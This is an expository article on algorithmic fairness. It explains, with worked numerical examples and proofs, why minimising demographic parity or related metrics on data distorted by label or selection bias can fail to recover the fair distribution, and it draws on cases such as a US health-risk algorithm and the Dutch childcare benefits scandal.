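# When minimising a fairness metric fails to recover the fair distribution

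## The fair distribution, the observed data and the metric

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how models treat different groups of people, for example whether a credit model turns down more women than men, or a fraud model flags more foreigners than citizens. Much of the field's work relies on fairness metrics, numbers that express how far apart a model's results for two groups are, usually with zero as the ideal. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) says that a developer typically selects a fairness metric, minimises it for a model, and then claims that the model is fair.

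Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, describes a similar habit of treating fairness as an optimisation problem. The developer maximises predictive accuracy while keeping the difference between groups within some limit. Most methods put little or no restriction on how the model meets that limit. For example, a developer can make a CV-screening model pick more women by lowering the score women need, and software packages will often search for the new cut-off automatically.

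A good score on a fairness metric is not enough to show that a model is fair. Developers compute the metric on the data they have, and if biased labelling or sampling distorted those data, the model with the best score may differ from the model that would be right in an undistorted population.

### Two distributions

Favier and colleagues define "right" by assuming two distributions. The fair distribution, P, gives the probability of every combination of features x, group a and label y before any bias enters. The available data come from the observed distribution, P_D. The label y is 1 for the favourable outcome and 0 for the unfavourable one. The disadvantaged group is a₀ and the other group is a₁. For a person with features x in group a, the true score is P(y = 1 | x, a), the chance of the favourable outcome in the fair distribution. The observed score, P_D(y = 1 | x, a), is what an ordinary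 model would learn from unlimited data.

Favier and colleagues call this the fair world framework. They contrast it with an older approach, in which a law or policy limits the group difference and the developer gives up as little accuracy as possible to stay within the limit. Fairness and accuracy compete under that approach. In a 2024 follow-up, *How to be Fair? A Discussion and Future Perspectives*, Favier and Calders argue that this competition has no ethical meaning, because anyone who intervenes to make a model fairer already believes that the data are flawed, and flawed data are a poor basis for measuring accuracy. In their view, accuracy should be measured under P, and if P satisfies a fairness criterion, a model that reproduces P satisfies it too.

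Two kinds of bias can make P_D differ from P. Under label bias, everyone stays in the data but some recorded labels are wrong. Under selection bias, the labels are right but some people are missing. In both cases, the probability that a person is mislabelled or missing depends on their group and true label.

The standard example of label bias is an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients have worse access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill White patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic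 Bias*, patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above were automatically identified for enrolment, and Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In the notation above, y = 1 means high need, but the spending records give some very sick Black patients y = 0. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so comparing its output with those records would not have exposed the problem.

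Selection bias is harder to document because the data contain no record of the people who are missing. Favier and colleagues illustrate it with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, as Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). From April 2013 to November 2019, the authorities used a risk classification model to select benefit applications for manual checks, and for most of that time, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Favier and colleagues say the training data came from the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a register that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If Dutch people report foreigners more readily than they report each other, such a register will miss more of the Dutch citizens who commit fraud than of the foreigners who do.

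The register existed. An anonymous report from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, NL Times reported in *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the register, in part for incorrect and obsolete entries, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022).

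But the model probably did not learn from the FSV. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the state secretary for finance, told parliament that staff had built the model mainly from applications they had earlier checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. Later they added applications that the model had selected and some that they had picked at random.

That is still a selection problem, and arguably a more instructive one. An application that nobody checks gets no label, so once the model decided whom to check, its past scores shaped its future data. According to the same letter, the nationality indicator lost influence over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, which hints that the early data lacked such examples. The agency dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. The letter also mentions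 better guidance for applicants as a possible reason, so the decline is suggestive at most. Some labels were probably wrong too. When applicants sent no documents, or the agency failed to register them properly, staff cut benefits without good reason, and such a case could return to the model as an example of an incorrect application. Almost 93,000 applications went to manual checks this way, according to the official review *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which also cites a parliamentary inquiry's finding that the model had no statistical correction for bias.

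### What the metrics compare

Write ŷ for a model's yes-or-no prediction. Demographic parity asks that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, and the demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between the rates:

DPD = | P(ŷ = 1 | a₁) − P(ŷ = 1 | a₀) |

In an example from Weerts, a screening model selects 60% of men and 33% of women, so the DPD is 0.27. For a model that outputs scores, the DPD uses each group's average score instead of its selection rate.

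Equal opportunity looks only at people whose label is positive:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a₀) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a₁)

A model that shortlists 80 of every 100 qualified applicants in both groups meets this condition, however many qualified applicants each group has.

Equalised odds keeps that condition and adds its counterpart for people whose label is negative, which makes the false positive rates equal:

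P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, a₀) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, a₁)

The model that shortlists 80 of every 100 qualified applicants must also shortlist unqualified applicants at the same rate in each group, say 10 in every 100. A developer uses either condition as a metric by measuring the gap between its two sides.

We're All Equal (WAE) is an assumption about labels, with no model in it. It holds that group makes no difference to the label once the features are known:

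P(y = 1 | x, a₀) = P(y = 1 | x, a₁) for every x

Two job candidates with the same experience have the same chance of getting the job, whatever their race.

Computing a model's DPD requires only a representative sample of each group, without labels. Equal opportunity and equalised odds also require labels, and on biased data "people whose label is positive" can only mean people whose recorded label is positive.

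Demographic parity can also describe true labels, in which case it means equal base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. Favier and colleagues study two versions of the fair world, one with equal base rates and one with WAE, and the two can conflict. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with a strong record and 10% of people with a weak record merit a positive label, so WAE holds. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other have a strong record, the base rates are 35% and 25%.

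Nobody has observed either version, so the existence of a fair distribution and the criterion it satisfies are both assumptions. Sometimes the criterion is easy to choose. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, as Weerts notes, so a "fair" distribution with equal base rates would be medically wrong. In hiring or lending, people disagree, partly for moral reasons. A link between group and label can come from bad measurement or from real inequality in society, and Weerts argues that no one can tell which from the dataset alone. Similarly, Favier and Calders acknowledge that when a model satisfies demographic parity, it is unclear whether the intervention has removed a bias or replaced it with another. Observed data can rule out some combinations of assumptions about P and the bias, but this does not confirm any of the remaining ones.

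### The true score and the best classifier

Even if the assumptions about P are correct, training on biased data might recover the true scores or only the best classifier. Favier and Calders use the stricter standard, under which an intervention works if it brings the model's score into line with the true score. The looser standard requires only the Bayes-optimal classifier under P, which has the lowest possible error and predicts positive wherever the true score exceeds one half. The true scores are enough to determine this classifier, but a model can match it even when its own scores are wrong.

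In this example, two groups have 200 people each. In each group, 100 people have a strong record, 60 of whom merit a positive label, and 100 have a weak record, 10 of whom merit one. The true scores are 0.6 and 0.1 in both groups, so WAE holds, and both base rates are 70 in 200. The best classifier accepts everyone with a strong record and nobody else.

If prejudiced assessors relabel a random tenth of the disadvantaged group's positives as negative, the group's observed scores fall to 0.54 and 0.09. Both scores are wrong, but the cut-off at one half still falls between them, so a model that learns them makes the same decisions as the best classifier. If the assessors relabel 40% of the positives, the scores fall to 0.36 and 0.06, and the model rejects the entire disadvantaged group. The decisions change once the assessors relabel more than one in six positives.

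Moving a cut-off may be enough to repair decisions. Favier and colleagues observe that converting observed scores into true ones keeps the ranking within each group intact, so it affects predictions in the same way as giving each group its own threshold. In the example with 40% relabelling, a threshold of 0.3 for the disadvantaged group (60% of one half) restores the right decisions. Any threshold between 0.06 and 0.36 would work there, because the example has only two kinds of record. With finely graded records, the developer would need to know the relabelling rate and could not work it out from the data alone.

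Some uses also require more than correct decisions at a threshold of one half. The health algorithm filled places from the top of the ranking, so even a modest error in one group's scores could change who got a place.

### Three ways to miss

The fair model may not minimise the metric on the biased data. In the example of 400 people, suppose that all recorded labels are correct, but half of the disadvantaged group's positives never enter the dataset. That leaves 70 people with a strong record and 95 with a weak one. Their true scores average about 0.31, because weak records are now overrepresented, while the other group's average is still 0.35. The true scores therefore have a DPD of about 0.04, while a useless model that gives everyone 0.35 has a DPD of zero. Favier and colleagues proved that when the fair base rates are equal, selection bias that depresses one group's positives and leaves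 the other group alone always gives the true scores a nonzero DPD, unless the features carry no information about the label in the affected group. A developer who drives the DPD to zero on such data moves away from the fair distribution.

Label bias removes nobody from the data, and the true scores keep their DPD of zero, but many other models also have a DPD of zero. Swapping the scores in the disadvantaged group, so that strong records get 0.1 and weak ones 0.6, leaves the average at 0.35. The metric cannot distinguish this absurd model from the true one. Favier and colleagues argue that rebalancing the labels in the health algorithm is not enough, because the labels of the right patients have to change, and changing the wrong ones may lead even further from the fair world. Weerts makes a similar point about hiring. An employer may suspect that prejudice influenced past decisions without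 knowing which CVs it affected, and equalising the error rates then helps the right candidates only by luck.

When models have equally good fairness scores, developers normally choose the most accurate one. But they measure accuracy against the biased labels, so the right classifier can satisfy the fairness constraint and still score lower on accuracy than a worse one. In the earlier dataset, where assessors relabelled 40% of the disadvantaged group's positives as negative, the classifier that accepts every strong record accepts half of each group, which gives a DPD of zero. It also meets equal opportunity, because it accepts 60 of the 70 positives in the advantaged group and 36 of the 42 recorded positives in the disadvantaged one, which is six in seven in each group. A classifier that rejects everyone also trivially meets both constraints.

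| Classifier | Correct by the recorded labels | Correct by the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every strong record | 280 of 400 (70%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Reject everyone | 288 of 400 (72%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |

No classifier that satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity gets more than 288 of the recorded labels right, and rejecting everyone achieves that score. A developer who maximises measured accuracy under either constraint therefore ends up with the model that rejects everyone. Equalised odds does not help in this case, because the right classifier fails it on the recorded labels, accepting 64 of 158 negatives in the disadvantaged group and 40 of 130 in the other. On the true labels, it accepts 40 of 130 negatives in each group.

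## How biased labels and biased sampling change the data

Favier and colleagues assume that bias depends only on a person's group and true label. Two people in the same group who both have a positive true label are therefore equally likely to be mislabelled or missing from the data, even if one has a stronger record. Favier and Calders compare this to tossing a weighted coin for each person in the fair data, with the weight depending on the person's group and true label.

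Favier and Calders themselves call this assumption unrealistic, since a feature such as a foreign-sounding name can also provoke prejudice. It is still common. For example, *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which presents a method for writing assumptions about bias into a model, defines label bias entirely by the probability of each recorded label given the true label and the group. The assumption is useful because it yields exact formulas for how bias changes the data.

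In a small example, two groups have 200 people each, and the only feature has two values, "high" and "low". In each group, 100 people are high, with a true score of 0.8, and 100 are low, with a true score of 0.2. Each group therefore has 80 + 20 = 100 positives and a base rate of 0.5, so the fair distribution satisfies both demographic parity and WAE. Bias affects only the disadvantaged group, a₀. In the label version, assessors record half of that group's positives as negative, and in the selection version, half of its positives never enter the data.

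### Biased labels

Let v be the chance that a positive person's recorded label is negative, and w the chance that a negative person's recorded label is positive. Both can differ between groups. Someone with a positive recorded label is either a true positive whose label survived or a true negative whose label flipped. Write s for the true score and s_D for the observed score. Then

s_D = (1 − v) s + w (1 − s) = w + (1 − v − w) s

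Favier and colleagues proved that, within each group, the observed score is a linear function of the true score. In the label version, v is 0.5 and w is zero, so every score in group a₀ halves, to 0.4 for high and 0.1 for low. Nobody enters or leaves the data, so half of the group still has the higher score. The base rate is the average score, so it also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25.

Observed scores lie between w and 1 − v. In the label version, even a person certain to merit a positive label would have an observed score of 0.5.

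The formula also works in reverse. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived the inverse:

s = (s_D − w) / (1 − v − w)

It requires v + w to be less than 1. If the two chances add up to 1, everyone in the group has the same observed score, w, and the labels carry no information about the true scores. If they add up to more than 1, the line slopes downwards and the people with the best true scores get the worst observed ones. Menon and colleagues also proved the formula for flip chances that vary from person to person, but then a group no longer has a single line, and the observed scores can rank people differently from the true scores.

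Relabelling also changes the makeup of the negatives. In the fair distribution, 20 of group a₀'s 100 negatives are high. In the label version, 60 of the group's 150 recorded negatives are high, because 40 high positives have been relabelled as negatives.

### Biased sampling

For selection bias, let b+ be the chance that a positive member of the group stays in the data, and b− the chance that a negative member stays. Among people with the same features, the positives who remain are then proportional to b+ × s, and the negatives who remain are proportional to b− × (1 − s). Dividing one by the other gives the odds, the number of positives per negative:

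s_D / (1 − s_D) = (b+ / b−) × s / (1 − s)

Favier and colleagues derived from Bayes' theorem that selection bias multiplies the odds of everyone in the group, and the group's overall odds, by the same constant. In the selection version, b+ is 0.5 and b− is 1, so the constant is 1/2. The odds for high fall from 4 to 2, a score of 2/3. The odds for low fall from 1/4 to 1/8, a score of 1/9. The group's overall odds fall from 1 to 1/2, a base rate of 1/3.

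Only the ratio of b+ to b− affects the scores. Losing half of the positives has the same effect as collecting every negative twice, as Blum and Stangl (2019) also point out in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Unlike label bias, selection bias does not change scores of exactly 0 or 1.

The mix of features does change, because high people are more often positive and so go missing more often. In group a₀, the chance of staying in the data is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6 for a high person and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.9 for a low one. If the group starts with 100 of each, 60 high people and 90 low people remain, so the share of high people drops from 50% to 40%.

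Within each label, however, the mix of features stays the same. Of the group's 50 remaining positives, 40 are high, which is 80%, as before. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study the same structure as it arises over time. In their example, a hospital trained a model on data from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become more common in one group, but the mix of symptoms is unchanged among that group's sick patients and among its healthy patients.

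Asiaee and Aryan proved that a fixed classifier keeps its true positive rate (the share of positives it accepts) and its false positive rate (the share of negatives it accepts) in each group. Its overall rate of positive predictions moves with the base rate:

positive predictions = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

A classifier that accepts everyone who is high has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, with or without selection bias. It accepts 50% of group a₀ in the fair distribution (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) but 40% under selection bias (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2), so its DPD rises from 0 to 0.1.

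The table shows group a₀ before and after each bias. The other group keeps the values of the fair distribution throughout.

| Group a₀ | Fair distribution | Label version | Selection version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Score for high | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Score for low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| Share of people who are high | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
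| Share of high among recorded positives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of high among recorded negatives | 20% | 40% | 20% |

### A common form

Real data can easily have both problems. Few qualified members of a group may apply to a company because they have other options, and a prejudiced manager may then underrate those who do. Blum and Stangl combine the two biases in one model. People first drop out of the disadvantaged group according to their true label, with chances b+ and b− of staying. Each positive who stays then has a chance v of getting a negative label. With c = b− / b+, the observed score is

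s_D = (1 − v) s / ((1 − c) s + c)

Setting v to zero gives pure selection bias, and setting c to 1 gives one-sided label bias. If half of group a₀'s positives are missing and assessors mislabel half of the remaining positives, c is 2 and v is 0.5. The scores then fall to 1/3 for high and 1/18 for low.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, noticed that this formula and several others in the literature share one form. Each is a linear fractional transformation, which means a linear function of s divided by another:

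s_D = (k s + l) / (m s + n)

| Process | Observed score |
|---|---|
| Labels flip in both directions | w + (1 − v − w) s |
| Positives and negatives go missing, and some remaining positives lose their label | (1 − v) s / ((1 − c) s + c) |
| A group's base rate shifts while features given the label stay the same | s / ((1 − α) s + α) |

In the last row, α is the group's true base-rate odds divided by its observed base-rate odds. In the selection version, the odds fall from 1 to 1/2, so α is 2, the same as c. A missing-data problem and a change in the base rate can therefore have the same effect on the scores. Repeated rounds of bias also fit this form, because composing two linear fractional transformations gives another.

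The common form makes it easy to check whether bias changes the order of people within a group. For two people with true scores s₁ and s₂, subtracting the observed scores gives

(k n − l m)(s₁ − s₂) / ((m s₁ + n)(m s₂ + n))

The denominator is positive for all of these processes, so a person with a higher true score also has a higher observed score as long as k n − l m is positive. For two-way label flips, this quantity is 1 − v − w, so the flip chances must add up to less than 1, as before. For the combined model it is (1 − v) c, which is positive unless every positive loses their label or no negatives remain in the data. For a shift in the base rate it is α. Quite severe bias can therefore leave the ranking within a group unchanged.

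The bias can, however, change the order between groups. In the label version, high members of group a₀ have an observed score of 0.4 and high members of the other group have 0.8, though their true scores are equal. If assessors mislabelled 80% of group a₀'s positives, the observed score of its high members would drop to 0.16, below the 0.2 of the other group's low members.

### From scores to thresholds

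Because scores keep their order within a group, every cut-off on the true score has an equivalent cut-off on the observed score. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved this in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) for a broad family of processes that includes label flips and shifted base rates. Putting the best classifier's cut-off, s = 1/2, into the formulas gives the biased group a matching cut-off of (1 − v + w) / 2 for two-way label flips and (1 − v) / (1 + c) for the combined model.

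In the label version, the cut-off is 0.25, between the observed scores of 0.1 and 0.4. In the selection version, it is 1/3, between 1/9 and 2/3. With either cut-off, the model accepts everyone with the higher score and rejects everyone with the lower score, as the best classifier does. Correcting the scores would give the same decisions as moving the group's cut-off.

A developer who leaves the cut-off at one half for both groups happens to make the right decisions in the selection version, because 2/3 is still above the cut-off. The decisions would change only if more than three-quarters of the group's positives were missing. In the label version, the same developer rejects everyone in group a₀, and would do so whenever assessors mislabelled more than three in eight of its positives. But if labels flip equally often in both directions, v and w cancel out and one half remains the right cut-off,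 provided each chance is below one half. Random clerical errors therefore need not change the best decisions, even if they are more common in one group.

In both versions of the example, the correct cut-off equals the group's observed base rate, 0.25 in one and 1/3 in the other. This is partly a coincidence, because the true base rate happens to be one half. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues showed that a cut-off at the true base rate always corresponds to a cut-off at the observed one. If the true base rate were 0.3, cutting at the observed base rate would accept everyone with a true score above 0.3. That is too lenient for a developer who wants the fewest errors, but right for one who wants the lowest balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Menon and colleagues also found that balanced error is essentially the only measure a developer can optimise on corrupted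 data without knowing anything about the corruption. To optimise ordinary accuracy, someone has to supply v, w or c.

### What a fitted model learns

In practice, a developer has to estimate the probabilities in these formulas with a model. Logistic regression adds up the effects of the features on the logarithm of the odds. Selection bias multiplies the odds by b+ / b−, which adds a constant to their logarithm, so when the model's assumptions hold, only its constant term, the intercept, has to change. Researchers rely on this in case-control studies, which sample people with and without some outcome at different rates. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that logistic regression can still consistently estimate every coefficient except the intercept from such data.

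In the example, the odds for high are 16 times the odds for low in both the fair distribution (4 against 1/4) and the selection version (2 against 1/8). In the label version the ratio is only 6, so the feature looks less informative than it is.

When selection bias affects one group, only that group's intercept changes. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (Bhat, Reeves and Goldman-Mellor, 2021) notes that, in logistic regression, giving each group its own intercept is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold. Bhat and colleagues applied this by deliberately sampling unevenly to predict deaths by suicide from almost 45 million records of visits to Californian emergency departments. Their first training set had equal numbers of positive and negative records but ignored race. The resulting model had a coefficient of 0.12 for White patients and −1.06 for Black patients, and it identified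 91% of the positive records of White patients and 57% of those of Black patients. For the second training set, they drew the same number of records from every combination of group and label. The coefficients changed to −0.26 for White patients and −0.31 for Black patients, and the model identified 79% and 77% of their positive records. Both training sets came from the same source and differed mainly in how often each group's positives and negatives appeared.

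Such results depend on a model that can represent the true relationship. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) gives an example in which a logistic regression leaves out an interaction between features. Fitted to a large sample of the whole population, the regression estimates that exposure to oatmeal multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 4. After case-control sampling, the estimate is about 0.44, which reverses the apparent effect. The sampling gave more weight to a part of the population where the relationship was different, and the simple model could not fit both parts at once. Selection bias can therefore distort a fitted model's ranking within a group even when the observed probabilities are still in the right order.

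## Why demographic parity misses the fair distribution under selection bias

As the example of 400 people showed, selection bias can give even the true scores a nonzero DPD on the available data. Collecting more data from the same source does not fix this. Favier and colleagues proved this with two theorems, one about a single group and one comparing two groups.

In the selection version of the high-and-low example, half of group a₀'s positives are missing, which leaves 60 high people and 90 low ones. Their true scores, 0.8 and 0.2, average

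0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

Group a₁ has lost no members, so its average score is still 0.5. The true scores therefore have a demographic parity difference (DPD) of 0.06 on the biased sample and zero in the fair distribution.

### The theorem about one group

Theorem 6.4 in Favier et al. compares a group's true base rate with the average true score of the members who remain in the data. The average is below the base rate if positives are less likely to remain than negatives, and above it if they are more likely to remain. The two are equal if positives and negatives are equally likely to remain, or if the features carry no information about the label within the group. The theorem does not require the fair distribution to satisfy any fairness criterion.

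The proof starts by turning observed scores back into true ones. As before, c is b− / b+, so c is above 1 when positives go missing more often than negatives. Selection divides everyone's odds by c, and multiplying by c undoes this:

s / (1 − s) = c × s_D / (1 − s_D)

Solving for s gives a function f that converts any observed score into the true one:

s = f(s_D) = c s_D / (1 + (c − 1) s_D)

In the example, c is 2, and f turns the observed scores of 2/3 and 1/9 back into 0.8 and 0.2. Selection divides the group's overall odds by the same constant, so f also converts the observed base rate of 1/3 into the true base rate of 1/2.

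Favier and colleagues first use δ for b+ / b−, but in the proof of Theorem 6.4 they define it as the inverse, b− / b+. Their conversion formula, t / (δ + (1 − δ) t), and the rest of the proof are correct only with the first definition, in which δ is 1/c. The slip does not affect the theorem.

The next step is to find which way f curves. Its second derivative is

−2c (c − 1) / (1 + (c − 1) s_D)³

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the second derivative depends on c. When c is above 1, the second derivative is negative and f is concave, so its graph bends downwards. When c is below 1, f is convex and its graph bends upwards. When c is 1, f is a straight line that leaves every score unchanged.

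By Jensen's inequality, if f is concave, the average of its values is never more than its value at the average. This is because a straight line between two points on an arch runs below the arch, and any weighted average of the two points lies on that line. In the example, the two points are (1/9, 0.2) and (2/3, 0.8), and the average observed score in the sample is 1/3. At that position the line has a height of 0.44 and the curve has a height of 0.5.

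The theorem follows when the averages run over the people who remain in the data. Their observed scores average to the observed base rate, so for c above 1

average of s = average of f(s_D) ≤ f(observed base rate) = true base rate

The two sides are equal only if everyone in the group has the same score, meaning the features carry no information. For c below 1, f is convex, so the inequality reverses.

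Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the shift but not its size. A short calculation gives both. Let k(x) be the chance that a group member with features x stays in the data. Averaging over the people who remain amounts to weighting everyone in the original group by k, so

average true score in the sample − true base rate = Cov(s, k) / (average of k)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with higher scores tend to have a higher chance of staying. When that chance depends only on the label, k equals b− + (b+ − b−) s, and the shift becomes

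(b+ − b−) × Var(s) / (b+ p + b− (1 − p))

where p is the true base rate and Var(s) is the variance of the true scores within the group. In the example this is −0.5 × 0.09 / 0.75 = −0.06, as before. The better the features separate positives from negatives, the larger the variance and the larger the shift.

### The theorem about two groups

Theorem 6.5 adds the assumption that the fair distribution has equal base rates. It applies when selection works in opposite directions in the two groups, or in one group only. Positives in a₀ must be at most as likely to stay as negatives, positives in a₁ must be at least as likely to stay as negatives, and at least one comparison must be strict. The features must also be informative about the label in a group where the comparison is strict. Under these conditions, the DPD of the true scores on the biased data does not approach zero as the dataset grows.

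By Theorem 6.4, the average for a₀ is at or below the common base rate, the average for a₁ is at or above it, and at least one of them differs from it, so the two averages differ. The argument is the same with the groups swapped. If group a₁ in the example also lost half of its negatives, its remaining members would have an average true score of 0.56, and the DPD of the true scores would double to 0.12.

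Favier and colleagues point out that the result holds for any reconstruction with equal base rates, even if it isn't the actual fair distribution, as long as the developer believes that selection affected only one group. For instance, a developer who sees base rates of 1/3 and 1/2 might wrongly decide that group a₀ is intact and that group a₁ has lost half of its negatives. That would make both true base rates 1/3 and give everyone in a₁ the same scores as their counterparts in a₀, 2/3 and 1/9. The average score on the data would be 1/3 for a₀ and about 0.39 for a₁, so the model the developer considers fair would have a DPD of about 0.06.

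The theorem is about average scores and does not automatically apply to yes-or-no predictions. With equal base rates, the true scores satisfy demographic parity in the fair distribution, but the Bayes-optimal classifier may not. Suppose three-quarters of a group have a true score of 0.6 and the rest have 0.2. The base rate is 0.5, but a cut-off at 0.5 accepts 75% of the group. In the running example, the best classifier does accept half of each group, and selection bias raises its measured DPD to 0.1, as shown earlier.

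### How far a zero overshoots

A method that drives the measured DPD to zero could start from the true scores and add 0.06 to everyone in group a₀, giving scores of 0.86 and 0.26. The group's average on the biased sample is then 0.5, the same as for a₁. In the real population, half of the group has the higher score, so its average is 0.56. The model now favours a₀ by 0.06, which equals the gap removed from the biased sample.

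The form of the adjustment hardly matters. High people make up 50% of the real group but only 40% of the sample, so any model that scores high people above low people has a higher average for the group in the population than in the sample, by one-tenth of the difference between the two scores. If such a model matches a₁'s average of 0.5 on the sample, its average for the group in the population is above 0.5. Lowering a₁'s scores instead leaves the same difference between the groups in the population.

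The overshoot also lowers accuracy. On the biased sample, the best classifier accepts the 60 high members of a₀, but demographic parity requires 75 acceptances. The most accurate way to reach 75, judged by the recorded labels, is to accept 15 of the 90 low members as well, or one in six. Applied to the full group of 200, this rule accepts about 117 people, or 58%, compared with 50% of a₁. Its accuracy in a₀ falls from 80% to 75%, because four in five of the additional people it accepts have a negative true label.

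In practice, developers start from the observed scores, and the zero-DPD model can still improve on those. The observed scores of 2/3 and 1/9 would average 0.39 in the real population, which is 0.11 too low. Adding 1/6 to both brings the DPD on the sample to zero and the population average to 0.56, which is 0.06 too high, so the error is half as large. But this improvement depends on how informative the features are. In the table, selection again removes half of group a₀'s positives, and the correct population average is always 0.5.

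| True scores, high and low | DPD of the true scores on the sample | Population average, observed scores | Population average after forcing zero DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

When the features are useless, forcing the DPD to zero is exactly the right correction. In the last row, it raises the error from about 0.06 to 0.10. With perfect features, the observed scores would already be correct, because selection does not change scores of 0 or 1, but their DPD on the sample would still be 0.17. Good features therefore make an ordinary model less sensitive to selection bias but make its measured DPD more misleading.

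In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) treated four real datasets with little disparity as fair, injected bias into them, and computed the same metrics on the fair and biased versions. Non-random selection distorted measured demographic parity, while label bias left it unchanged. With predictive features and enough data, models trained on selected data stayed close to the fair baseline except at extreme levels of bias. The researchers concluded that selection bias is more of a problem for evaluating models than for training them. In their simulations, some methods that pushed the measured disparity towards zero disadvantaged the privileged group.

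Favier and colleagues expect this overshoot from any method that minimises the disparity of a model's outputs on selected data, whether it adds the DPD to the training objective or adjusts predictions afterwards. Methods that change the data before training can avoid it. Reweighing, for example, balances the labels between groups and can sometimes exactly reverse the selection.

### Measuring on an unbiased sample

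The problem comes from the sample over which the developer averages the scores, so using a representative sample of each group removes it. The true scores then average to the true base rates. If these are equal across groups, the true scores have a DPD of zero, and the developer can minimise the DPD without moving away from them.

The DPD can be computed without labels, which makes this remedy easier to apply. When people are missing from the training data only because nobody labelled them, as with the Dutch benefit applications that officials never checked, the organisation already has their features. When qualified people never applied, it needs another source, such as a survey of the population applicants come from. Favier and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why, in simulations by Wick and colleagues, a model that computed its DPD on unbiased, unlabelled data performed well under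 selection bias while other fairness-aware models did not.

In the running example, suppose the developer trains on the biased labels, gets scores of 2/3 and 1/9 for group a₀, and then multiplies the group's odds by a constant until its average score matches a₁'s average of 0.5. If the developer computes a₀'s average on an unbiased sample, the constant is 2 and the scores return to exactly 0.8 and 0.2. If the developer computes it on the biased sample, the constant is about 2.9 and the scores end up at 0.85 and 0.27.

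The type of adjustment still matters on the unbiased sample. Adding a constant to the observed scores instead of multiplying the odds gives scores of about 0.78 and 0.22, which are slightly wrong even though the DPD is also zero. On the unbiased sample, the fair model has the best DPD, but other models can have the same DPD. The developer also has to be right that the fair base rates are equal and that a₁'s average is a sound target.

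### Might, must and never

In 2023, Favier and colleagues wrote that the disparity of the recovered fair distribution "might (and under stricter conditions, must)" stay above zero. In the 2024 discussion paper, Favier and Calders write that the original fair distribution "never" satisfies demographic parity on the biased data. The theorem does not prove this stronger claim, which is false.

In the simplest counterexample, two identical groups undergo identical selection. If both groups in the running example lose half of their positives, the true scores average 0.44 in each, and the DPD is zero. The DPD is also zero if people go missing at random within each group, even at very different rates, because c is then 1 in both. Legast and colleagues found that randomly removing members of the disadvantaged group had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller. *Underrepresentation, Label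 Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that shrinking the disadvantaged group's share of the data affected model fairness much less than label bias did.

In these cases, identical groups and identical selection produce equal observed base rates, so nobody would think of intervening. But the claim also fails when the data show a disparity. Suppose group a₁ has more informative features, with true scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and loses about 32% of its positives while a₀ loses half. The observed base rates are then about 0.41 and 0.33, which looks like a disadvantage for a₀. Yet the true scores average 0.44 in both groups, so their DPD is zero.

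Such a match is a coincidence, and small changes remove it. If both groups lose exactly half of their positives, and a₁'s scores are still 0.9 and 0.1, the true scores average 0.39 in a₁ and 0.44 in a₀, so the DPD is about 0.05 even though both groups were treated the same. Favier and colleagues make the general point that the DPD is not guaranteed to be zero when selection affects both groups in the same way. The claim would be accurate if it said that the DPD must be positive when selection works against only one group or in opposite directions in the two groups, and usually is positive when it works in the same direction in both.

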